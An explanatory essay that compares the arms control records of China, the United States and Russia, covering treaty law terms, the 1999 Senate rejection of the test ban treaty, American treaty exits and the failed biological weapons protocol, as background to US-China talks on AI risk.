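# China's arms control record compared with those of the United States and Russia

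## The dispute and the terms it turns on

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or sell, usually with some way of checking on one another. The United States and the Soviet Union began in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, with a crisis hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Over the following decades, Washington and Moscow negotiated a series of treaties that capped and later cut their nuclear forces. China, which kept a far smaller arsenal, was not part of those treaties. It joined agreements open to all states mostly in the 1980s and 1990s.

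New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and no treaty now caps the number of warheads held by China, Russia or the United States. China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

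In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire writes that China has a poor record of abiding by the arms control commitments it does make, and that under present conditions it would be unlikely to abide by an AI safety agreement either. McGuire ran US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, so his judgment carries some weight, but he does not say in the essay which commitments he means. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *No to an AI armistice with China* reaches the same conclusion from a broader list of grievances, including COVID-19, spy balloons and carbon emissions, most of which have nothing to do with arms control.

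The reply is that the United States and Russia would fail the same test. Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, made this case against the United States in 2020 by listing agreements it had left or declined to join. The US-funded broadcaster Voice of America found his list partly true and partly misleading in *Fact, Fiction in China’s Critique of U.S. Arms Control*. On Russia, Pranay Vaddi (2019) testified to a US congressional commission in *An Emerging China-Russia Axis?* that Moscow had over the previous decade violated, or stopped carrying out, agreements its leaders found disadvantageous. He also described China's record in global agreements as "mixed", a milder verdict than McGuire's.

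The question matters in practice because Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, and in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue now existed, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither arrangement has any means of enforcement or verification (the inspections, data exchanges and monitoring that parties use to check one another), according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China's record therefore matters mainly for any stricter agreement that might follow. Not everyone accepts arms control as the yardstick. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that McGuire treats a conversation about reducing risks as if it were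 a negotiation over binding limits.

### From signature to expiry

Much of the disagreement depends on what a state has promised at a given moment, which can be determined fairly exactly under treaty law. Most of the relevant rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, although American officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states through their settled practice.

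Negotiators first settle a treaty's text, and governments then sign it. When a treaty requires ratification, as arms control treaties generally do, signing it does not yet bind a state to its terms. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signature authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to continue the process.

Ratification is the domestic approval that turns a signed treaty into a binding obligation once the treaty is in force. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides, and in Russia, parliament passes a law. The government then delivers a formal document to the other party or to the treaty's official custodian. Lawyers often reserve the term "ratification" for this last, international step, the sense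 used in the Vienna Convention. A state that missed the original signing can accede instead, a single act with the same legal effect as ratification, according to the glossary of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. China acceded to the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

A ratified treaty is not binding until it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for that. A two-state treaty normally takes effect when both sides exchange their ratifications, but the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty requires ratification by all of 44 named states. It opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force. The Vienna Convention uses "contracting state" for a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty, and "party" only once the treaty is in force for that state. Under these definitions, the states that have ratified the test ban treaty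 are contracting states but not yet parties.

Some treaties have an expiry date, and letting one lapse does not violate it. New START, signed in 2010, was due to expire in 2021, but the United States and Russia used its one permitted extension of five years. Other treaties have no end date but include a withdrawal clause, which typically allows a party to leave if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The departing state must give notice, usually of three or six months, and its obligations normally continue until the notice period ends.

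### What a signature alone requires

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must still, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, a step known as "unsigning". President Trump ended the duty for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019, when he announced that the United States would not join the treaty, which it had signed under President Obama. This was not a withdrawal in the strict sense, because the United States had never been a party.

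Article 18 also covers a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, but the duty then holds only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed". The test ban treaty has been waiting for three decades, so on a literal reading, a state that only signed it may, oddly, have a firmer interim duty than one that also ratified it.

The scope of the duty is less certain than its existence. The convention does not list forbidden acts, and a signatory need not observe every clause of a treaty it has not ratified. The usual understanding is that a signatory must not do anything that would make the treaty pointless. For the test ban, a nuclear test explosion is the obvious candidate. The question matters for all three states because each has signed the test ban and none has a ratification in effect.

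### Treaties and political commitments

The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the document is called. A "protocol" or an "exchange of notes" can be a treaty, and a joint declaration by two presidents may not be one. A public promise that the governments did not intend to be legally binding is a political commitment.

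The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a non-binding agreement, although both its critics and its defenders often call it a treaty. The 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans will keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons is also non-binding. China has made other non-binding promises in its own region, including, according to Vaddi, its declaration with the Southeast Asian states on conduct in the South China Sea. A state can also make a promise by itself, such as a testing moratorium, which is a declared halt to nuclear explosive tests kept without a test ban treaty in force.

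Political commitments are quick to make because they need no ratification, and they are also easy to drop. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. A government that drops such a commitment may damage its reputation, but it does not violate a treaty.

### Refusal, exit and breach

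With those rules in place it is possible to separate four acts that writers on both sides tend to run together.

**Refusal** means declining to sign, ratify or negotiate. It breaks no obligation. All three countries have refused arms control measures: China turned down an American invitation to nuclear talks in Vienna in June 2020, the United States opposed an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, and Russia has stayed out of the Arms Trade Treaty.

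**Lawful exit** means leaving a treaty openly, under its own withdrawal clause and after the required notice. The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 is the standard example. Other governments may think the reasons are bad, as President Putin did then, but they know the date the obligations end.

**Open breach** is harder to define. A state commits one when it openly stops doing what a treaty requires while the treaty still binds it. The difficult cases are suspensions, in which a state remains a party but stops meeting its obligations. The Vienna Convention allows suspension in some circumstances, including a material breach by another party. Article 60, as reprinted by the intergovernmental legal body AALCO, defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's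 purpose. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, when Putin said that it could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites at such a time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Washington called the suspension legally invalid. If Washington was right, Russia's refusal of inspections after that date was an open breach.

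A **secret breach** is a violation of an obligation by a state that claims to honor it. The accused state nearly always denies the charge, so outsiders must rely on verification or on intelligence that governments seldom publish in full. For example, the United States accused Russia of producing a cruise missile prohibited by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and Russia denied that the missile violated the treaty.

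These acts are easily confused, as McGuire's essay shows. In consecutive sentences, he cites China's "longstanding refusal" to agree to substantive measures with the United States and its poor record of keeping its commitments. There is plenty of evidence for the refusal, but it is not evidence that China broke its commitments. Fu's list, which is directed at the United States, has a similar problem. He presented it as a list of things missing from the Compliance Report, the US State Department's annual assessment of how the United States and other states keep their arms control commitments. Yet most of his items are exits, refusals or delays in negotiation. Only one, the unfinished destruction of American chemical weapons, concerned whether the United States was meeting an obligation that bound it at the time.

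### The main agreements

The table gives the position at the end of 2026. Two Russian entries are fairly recent, as Russia left the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021 and revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty in November 2023.

| Agreement | What it limits | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Bars five recognized nuclear powers from passing on nuclear weapons and all other members from acquiring them | Party since 1970 | Party since 1970 | Party since 1992 |
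| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons | Party since 1975 | Party since 1975 | Party since 1984 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons and requires the destruction of existing stocks | Party since 1997 | Party since 1997 | Party since 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), not in force | Bans all nuclear test explosions | Signed 1996, never ratified | Signed 1996, ratified 2000, revoked ratification 2023 | Signed 1996, never ratified |
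| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Limited US and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles | Withdrew 2002, ending the treaty | Party until 2002 | Never a party |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Withdrew 2019, ending the treaty | Party until 2019; suspended that year | Never a party |
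| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Permits unarmed observation flights over other members' territory | Withdrew 2020 | Withdrew 2021 | Never a party |
| New START, 2010 | Held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Party until expiry in February 2026 | Suspended participation 2023; treaty expired February 2026 | Never a party |
| Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) | Sets standards for exports of conventional arms and prohibits sales that would assist genocide or war crimes | Signed 2013, renounced 2019 | Never signed | Party since 2020 |

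China is now a party to four of the agreements in the table, while the United States and Russia are parties to three each. This count makes China's record look better than it is, because none of those four agreements limits the number of nuclear weapons China may own.

The treaties that did impose such limits, or that restricted missiles and missile defenses, were agreements between Washington and Moscow. China was never a party to the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty or New START, so it could not violate or leave them, and it deserves no credit for keeping them. For most of the period, its absence was not a refusal in the sense above. In Kühn, Arbatov and colleagues' *Trilateral Arms Control?* (2020), the American contributor David Santoro writes that December 2018 was the first time a US president officially called for extending nuclear arms control beyond the two countries. Beijing has repeatedly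 turned down such proposals since then.

China has therefore had much less exposure than the United States or Russia. Exposure here means the number of binding, checkable limits a state has been under, and for how long. Of the nine agreements, only the Chemical Weapons Convention subjects China to compulsory international inspection.

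## Ratification: the test ban and the US Senate

The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on September 24, 1996, the day it opened for signature. Neither has ratified it, so they would score the same on a simple count of ratifications. But the US Senate voted the treaty down against the president's wishes, while in China no body independent of the leadership stood in the way of ratification.

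Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023 to match the status of the United States, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* in the Russian business daily Kommersant. The Duma, Russia's lower house, passed the revocation with no votes against. Russia remains a signatory, and its officials blame Washington for the treaty's failure to take effect.

The test ban treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states required for it to take effect, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). They are China, the United States and Russia; Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified; and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. If the first three all ratified, the treaty would still need the other six.

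### The Senate rule and the vote of October 1999

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 votes when all 100 take part, so 34 opponents can block it. The president sends the text to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee normally holds hearings and drafts a "resolution of ratification". Senators can attach conditions to this resolution before the full chamber votes on it. None of these steps has a deadline, so a committee chairman who dislikes a treaty can decline to take it up.

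President Clinton submitted the test ban treaty to the Senate in September 1997, but Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, did not take it up. He said his committee would first have to deal with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and amendments to the ABM Treaty, neither of which the administration had yet submitted. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* gives the fullest account of what followed. The association supports the treaty, but its account includes the opponents' arguments.

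In July 1999, all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings on the test ban treaty, and in September one of them threatened to hold up the Senate's business until the treaty reached the floor. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, was confident he already had the votes to defeat it. He surprised the Democrats by offering a quick vote after 18 hours of debate, bypassing the committee. The alternative was no vote until the next Congress, and they accepted.

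In 1999 the Senate held three days of hearings on the test ban treaty, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee. The INF Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days of floor debate.

Verification was one issue in the debate. The treaty provides for a network of 321 monitoring stations and, once in force, for on-site inspections of suspicious events. Clinton conceded that very small explosions would be hard to detect, but his defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that tests small enough to escape detection would not matter militarily. Republican opponents did not accept this, and Lott said afterwards that the treaty was unverifiable.

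The other question was whether American warheads would stay reliable without explosive tests. The administration relied on "stockpile stewardship", a program of simulations and laboratory experiments costing $4.5 billion a year. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, testified that confidence in the arsenal would inevitably decline without testing, that the program would not be fully working for ten more years, and that the treaty banned tests forever. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories spoke of "uncharted waters" but said they could support the treaty if Congress fully funded stewardship and adopted six safeguards proposed by Clinton. Under the last safeguard, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if the government could no longer certify a vital weapon without testing.

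The objection about the stockpile has weakened more than the one about verification. The United States has kept its arsenal in service since 1992 without a nuclear test explosion. The verification objection still partly holds. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's monitoring organization, says its network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. That is small for a nuclear explosion, but the treaty also bans smaller ones. Its inspections could help with these, but only after the treaty enters into force.

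By early October, both parties knew the treaty would fail, and many senators wanted to put off the vote. Sixty-two of them, including the Republicans Richard Lugar and John Warner, signed a letter favoring delay. Lott demanded that Clinton ask for a postponement and promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton agreed only to ask for a postponement. On October 12, the party leaders reached a tentative compromise, but changing the schedule needed the consent of all 100 senators, and a handful of conservatives who wanted the treaty defeated refused.

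The Senate rejected the treaty on October 13, with 48 senators in favor, 51 opposed and one voting "present". Forty-four Democrats and four Republicans supported it, and no Democrat voted against it. Joe Biden, then a senator, had warned in the final minutes of debate that the vote was about "ending the regime of arms control", according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999).

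The rushed schedule and partisanship probably explain why the Senate rejected the treaty outright instead of shelving it, but not why it fell 19 votes short. Lugar and Warner would have preferred to wait, yet both voted no, and nothing suggests that a longer debate would have changed enough of their colleagues' votes. The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, where a later Senate could take it up again, but none has. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification. President Biden officially reversed that position, but without practical result, as Kommersant notes.

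### Why China has not ratified

The Communist Party's leadership controls the agenda and membership of the Standing Committee, the legislative body that formally approves China's treaties. The committee occasionally resists ordinary legislation, but it has never rejected an arms control treaty. Chinese officials have said since about 2000 that the test ban is before the legislature, which is formally true but explains very little about the delay. The treaty has remained there for a quarter of a century because the leadership has not asked for a vote.

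Clinton wanted to ratify the treaty, but the Senate rejected it. China's leaders have faced no such obstacle from their legislature, so non-ratification is stronger evidence about their intentions than about those of American presidents.

A common explanation is that Beijing is waiting for Washington to ratify. This is plausible, because China would give up some freedom by ratifying, and the treaty would still not enter into force without the United States. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a suggestive precedent. China's legislature approved it in December 1996, but the government did not deliver its ratification until April 25, 1997, the same day as the United States and one day after the Senate's vote. However, the convention entered into force four days later, and any state that wanted to be an original party had to act by then. The deadline may explain the timing just as well as a wish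 to follow Washington.

Russia ratified the test ban in 2000, a year after the US Senate rejected it, which suggests that China does not have to wait for the United States. China also has its own reason to hold back, because a permanent ban would lock in a large American advantage in test data. China conducted 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, according to Liang, while the United States conducted more than 1,000. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up.

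If China is waiting for the United States to ratify the treaty, it should ratify soon after the United States does. The Senate has never consented to ratification, so nobody has been able to check this. Until it does, there is no way to tell whether China would follow Washington or wants to keep the option of testing. Floyd has proposed that all three powers ratify together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). That would get around the problem, because none of them could argue that another must move first.

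### What Senate consent costs

The test ban is the only treaty in the table below that the Senate voted down. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, is the source for all the tallies except the one for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the paper does not list.

| Treaty | Signed | Senate vote | For–against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, which barred all but underground tests | 1963 | 1963 | 80–19 |
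| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons | 1974 | 1990 | 98–0 |
| SALT II, which capped US and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers | 1979 | None; Carter withdrew it in 1980 | – |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | 1988 | 93–5 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 1997 | 74–26 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | 1999 | 48–51 |
| New START | 2010 | 2010 | 71–26 |

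The Senate approved the threshold treaty without opposition 16 years after it was signed, once Washington and Moscow had agreed on better verification. Both governments had said in 1976 that they would respect its limit in the meantime. They also said they would respect SALT II, but President Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986. An unratified treaty can therefore influence what governments do for years, although it depends entirely on their policy.

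Kreps and colleagues asked why some presidents get treaties through the Senate so much more easily than others. They start with a formal model in which each politician weighs military spending against everything else a country could buy. If a country devotes a share *m* of its resources to the military and its adversary devotes *n*, a politician values the result at (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *n*). The first term is what remains for civilian use. The fraction *m*/(*m* + *n*) is the share of some international prize that the country secures through its relative military strength, and *g*, which is higher for hawks than for doves, measures how much the politician cares about that prize.

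A sufficiently dovish president would want to cut arms even if the other side cheated. Undecided senators know this, so such a president's signature does not reassure them that a deal is safe, whereas a hawkish president's would, because a hawk would not accept cuts unless the adversary seemed likely to comply. The dovish president therefore needs an endorsement from a hawkish, well-informed senator, who can ask for concessions in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium. In their model, the endorsement remains informative even when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it, because a hawk would demand much larger ones to support an unsafe deal.

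The study then compares two pairs of treaties, each pair with one Republican and one Democratic president. Nixon's 1972 agreements passed the Senate by 88 to 2, and the concessions he made to the military were mostly things he wanted to do anyway. Carter had a harder time with SALT II. Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat whose judgment other senators trusted, asked for annual real increases in the defense budget of at least 4 to 5 percent, when Carter had proposed 3. Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent on December 12, 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he withdrew the treaty.

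The second pair of treaties shows the same difference after the Cold War. The Senate unanimously approved George W. Bush's 2002 strategic arms treaty with Russia. To get New START approved, President Obama had to agree to a major modernization of the American nuclear arsenal, and only 32 percent of the Republicans who voted supported the treaty.

Four cases cannot establish a general law, and the model leaves out how the foreign government might respond to the new spending. The pattern still appears in the full list of 15 agreements since 1945. All nine that Republican presidents signed won approval, compared with four of the six that Democrats signed. Kreps and colleagues do not find that difference statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few cases. They also infer from their model that growing polarization makes approval harder, particularly for Democratic presidents, and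 gives them a reason to bypass the Senate.

### Treaties and executive agreements

American presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, which binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does. A congressional-executive agreement needs only simple majorities in both houses, and Congress has usually authorized such agreements in advance through a broader law. An agreement on matters within the president's own powers needs no vote.

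Presidents use executive agreements far more often than treaties. The Senate approved only 19 treaties during the Obama administration, while Obama concluded 524 executive agreements in his first term alone, according to Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019). Nyarko mainly asked whether anything is lost when a president chooses the easier instrument. In a working-paper version, he took all 7,966 treaties and executive agreements that the State Department listed as in force between 1982 and 2012 and measured how long each stayed on the list. Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after he controlled for other factors that might affect how long an agreement lasts. The published article found the same when comparing treaties with congressional-executive agreements.

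This supports a favorable view of the Senate rule. If approval is difficult, presidents will seek it only for treaties that matter to them, and a treaty that passes will have supporters in both parties. The United States would then make fewer commitments than other countries but be more likely to keep them.

The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Koremenos (2019) objects to Nyarko's use of duration as a measure of commitment, and START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, illustrates the problem. It was removed from the State Department's list after it expired as planned in 2009, so it counts as an agreement that ended, although neither side had withdrawn. Presidents may also choose the treaty form for agreements they already expect to last, in which case Senate approval would explain less of their durability.

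Large Senate majorities have not stopped later presidents from abandoning arms control treaties. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, but the United States later withdrew from both. Presidents need the Senate's consent to enter a treaty, but in practice they have left treaties without asking for it.

On an unfavorable reading, the Senate makes American signatures unreliable. A foreign government may bargain for years and make concessions, then find that the president cannot win the Senate's consent. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* argues that the 1999 vote deprived the United States of the moral and legal authority to urge other countries not to test. The moral claim is easier to accept than the legal one, since the United States had signed the treaty and was still observing a moratorium on testing.

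Few agreements fail outright, however. Of the 15 that Kreps and colleagues list, 13 won approval, partly because presidents avoid submitting treaties they expect to lose. The United States is unreliable mostly between signature and ratification, especially when a Democratic president needs Republican votes. This is a narrower fault than bad faith, but a foreign negotiator would still have to plan for the possibility that a signed treaty won't be ratified.

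China's leaders, unlike an American president, can ratify whatever they sign, so a foreign government need not worry about a hostile legislature. But no opposition party or independent chamber has examined the promise, and the same leaders can reverse it without persuading one. For an AI agreement, the American risk is easier to see in advance, because a treaty would need the votes of 67 senators, whose views are mostly public. An executive agreement or a political commitment could take effect much faster, but the next president could drop it more easily than a treaty.

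### The moratoria and the order of October 2025

Because the treaty is not in force, restraint on testing rests mainly on each country's unilateral promises. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. China declared its moratorium in July 1996, after its last acknowledged test. Clinton renewed the American moratorium within hours of losing the Senate vote, and George W. Bush, who opposed the treaty as a presidential candidate, supported the moratorium. According to The Korea Times, there have been fewer than 12 nuclear test explosions in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before. North Korea carried out six of the recent tests.

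No inspectors verify these promises, and countries can abandon them without notice. This weakness became plain on October 30, 2025, when President Trump said he had directed the Department of War, as his administration calls the Defense Department, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) points out that this department does not test nuclear weapons. The Energy Department does, and many of its methods involve no nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought Trump meant explosive tests and others thought he meant missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the matter.

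In February 2026, the State Department accused China of having conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020, which China denies. Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that alleged Chinese testing had prompted Trump's testing order (Hansler and Atwood, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). Eleven days later, Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw said that the United States would return to testing, but not to the huge atmospheric explosions of the 1950s. It would match the very low-yield tests that Washington believes China and Russia are conducting, and Trump would decide the timing (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Yeaw also called the test ban treaty "a fig leaf" because its monitors could miss such tests, which is close to the argument that Republican senators made in 1999.

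Russia and China both replied by putting the responsibility on Washington. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to AP. China's foreign ministry called the American accusation a pretext for new tests and urged the five recognized nuclear powers to recommit to a moratorium. Beijing did not offer to ratify the treaty, which would have made its appeal more convincing.

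In August 2026, Yeaw was still defending preparations for explosive nuclear tests, Salem (2026) reported in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*. By late October, the United States had announced no such test. An underground explosion in Nevada on September 30 used only chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads.

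The United States has not formally renounced its 1996 signature of the test ban treaty, although it did renounce its signature of the Arms Trade Treaty. A nuclear explosion now would end its testing moratorium and, because the signature stands, invite the charge that it had defeated the purpose of a treaty it signed. American lawyers could answer that the United States had already made clear it would not ratify.

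## American exits from treaties and refusals to join

The Senate has kept the United States out of some treaties, but presidents acted without it in the decisions that critics of American reliability cite most often. Since 2001 presidents have pulled out of three arms control treaties and the Iran nuclear deal, renounced the American signature on the Arms Trade Treaty and halted talks on inspections for biological weapons. They also let New START lapse without accepting a Russian offer to keep its limits.

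### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defenses against long-range missiles. Each could defend two sites, later only one, with at most 100 interceptors per site. The idea was that a country sure it could retaliate has less reason to strike first, or to keep adding missiles to overwhelm the other side's defenses.

President George W. Bush gave Russia notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, after the six months the treaty required. He argued that the treaty was a relic of the Cold War and kept the United States from defending itself against a small missile attack by terrorists or a country such as North Korea. He did not accuse Russia of violating the treaty, but withdrew because the United States wanted to build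 missile defenses that it prohibited.

Critics answered that much of the testing could be done under the treaty or an amended version of it, and that Russia and China would respond to American defenses by building more offensive weapons. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, and in May 2002 he signed a new treaty with Bush reducing deployed warheads. But in June Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that had never entered into force and would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

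In 2018 Putin unveiled several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo, and presented them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. He may have wanted them anyway. But Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno cited the same two weapons when he explained why New START no longer served American interests (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*).

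### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to fill that gap, and in March 2001 the talks' chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text. It would have required each country to declare the sites most relevant to the ban, such as biodefense programs, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and facilities working with certain dangerous microbes. A new international organization would have made "transparency visits" to randomly chosen declared sites and further visits to resolve doubts about declarations. It could also have investigated when one member accused another of a violation.

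On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft Biological Weapons Protocol "even with changes". His main argument, in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001), was that the negotiators had copied the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose model does not work for biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of recognizable plants make them. Inspectors can visit all of those plants regularly, and an undeclared one is suspicious. But almost any sizable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands, and said that the list changed constantly.

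Any workable set of declarations would therefore cover a nearly arbitrary selection of sites, and inspectors would visit only a random sample of those. Most visits would be in countries with large biotechnology industries, which Washington thought the least likely to cheat. A government with a secret program could put it in a building it did not have to declare. Mahley said the United States had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information.

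His second objection was that the visits and declarations would expose secrets. The United States had the largest biodefense program of any country in the talks, and he said fuller declarations would put sensitive information about it at risk. Companies would have to protect trade secrets that an experienced visitor could infer from a production line's layout or a plant's capacity. If they used the draft's safeguards to withhold such details, a competitor or hostile government could treat the secrecy as evidence of wrongdoing.

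The objections that visits would reveal too little about cheats and too much about honest firms are compatible, because an honest firm declares its plant and allows visits, while a cheat works somewhere else. An AI agreement would raise a similar problem. Large data centers are few and conspicuous, like chemical plants, but people can copy a trained model and run it elsewhere.

Mahley also objected to demands by other delegations. Some wanted to abolish the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which exporting countries coordinate controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. He said parts of the draft would make the Senate's consent hard to get.

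### How other countries replied

By that point, about fifty countries had accepted Tóth's text as the basis for finishing the talks, according to *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen 2001), an account of the final session. The European Union said it disagreed with the American view that the text's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and that nothing could make it acceptable. Russia expressed "disappointment and anxiety". Iran complained that the other delegations could have saved years of work if the United States had made its position public earlier. China waited until the last day to blame "the position of one country" for making negotiations impossible.

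In reply to Mahley, Australia agreed that no system could verify the ban absolutely, but said that the protocol would make cheating more difficult and that the draft adequately protected confidential information. They disagreed partly about what inspections are for. Mahley judged the protocol by whether it would catch or deter a determined violator, while Australia thought it worth having if it made a violator work harder and take more risks. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, took a similar view at a congressional hearing reported in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley 2001), saying that the draft was imperfect but that completing it would improve American security.

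The other governments decided not to continue without the United States. It had the world's largest biotechnology industry, and diplomats expected China and Russia to stay out of a protocol that didn't include it. The delegations then spent three weeks trying to write a report but failed, mainly because some wanted to use it to blame the United States. The session ended on August 18.

*BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, cites an official close to the talks who said the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol. That probably overstates the agreement among the rest. Australia pointed out at the time that other delegations still had serious differences and that some had never shown much urgency. Rissanen reports a suspicion that several governments endorsed the text only because they expected the United States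 to block it. The protocol might have failed anyway, but the United States ensured that it did by rejecting both the draft and further negotiation.

Bush and Clinton officials also disagreed about whether another president would have decided differently. The Bush administration's review found 37 problems with the draft protocol, and Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, wrote that Clinton's administration would have "embraced" it.

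A quarter of a century later the convention still has no inspectors, so American suspicions about other countries' biological programs rest largely on intelligence.

### Trump's proposal for AI verification

President Trump appeared to reverse American policy on September 23, 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) advised the convention's members to spend less time analyzing the details and use the political opening.

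The United States gave few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by a longtime observer of the convention's meetings, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House published no document to explain it. The United States submitted no paper on the idea when the convention's working group met in December. DiNanno did present it at a lunchtime event in Geneva, where he suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said that AI might eventually support verification measures too, but he did not mention it when he closed by calling for new thinking about verification.

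These uses could be valuable, but they do not answer Mahley's objection. AI can sort through the information inspectors and governments have, yet someone must first agree to provide it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* says that such a system cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to.

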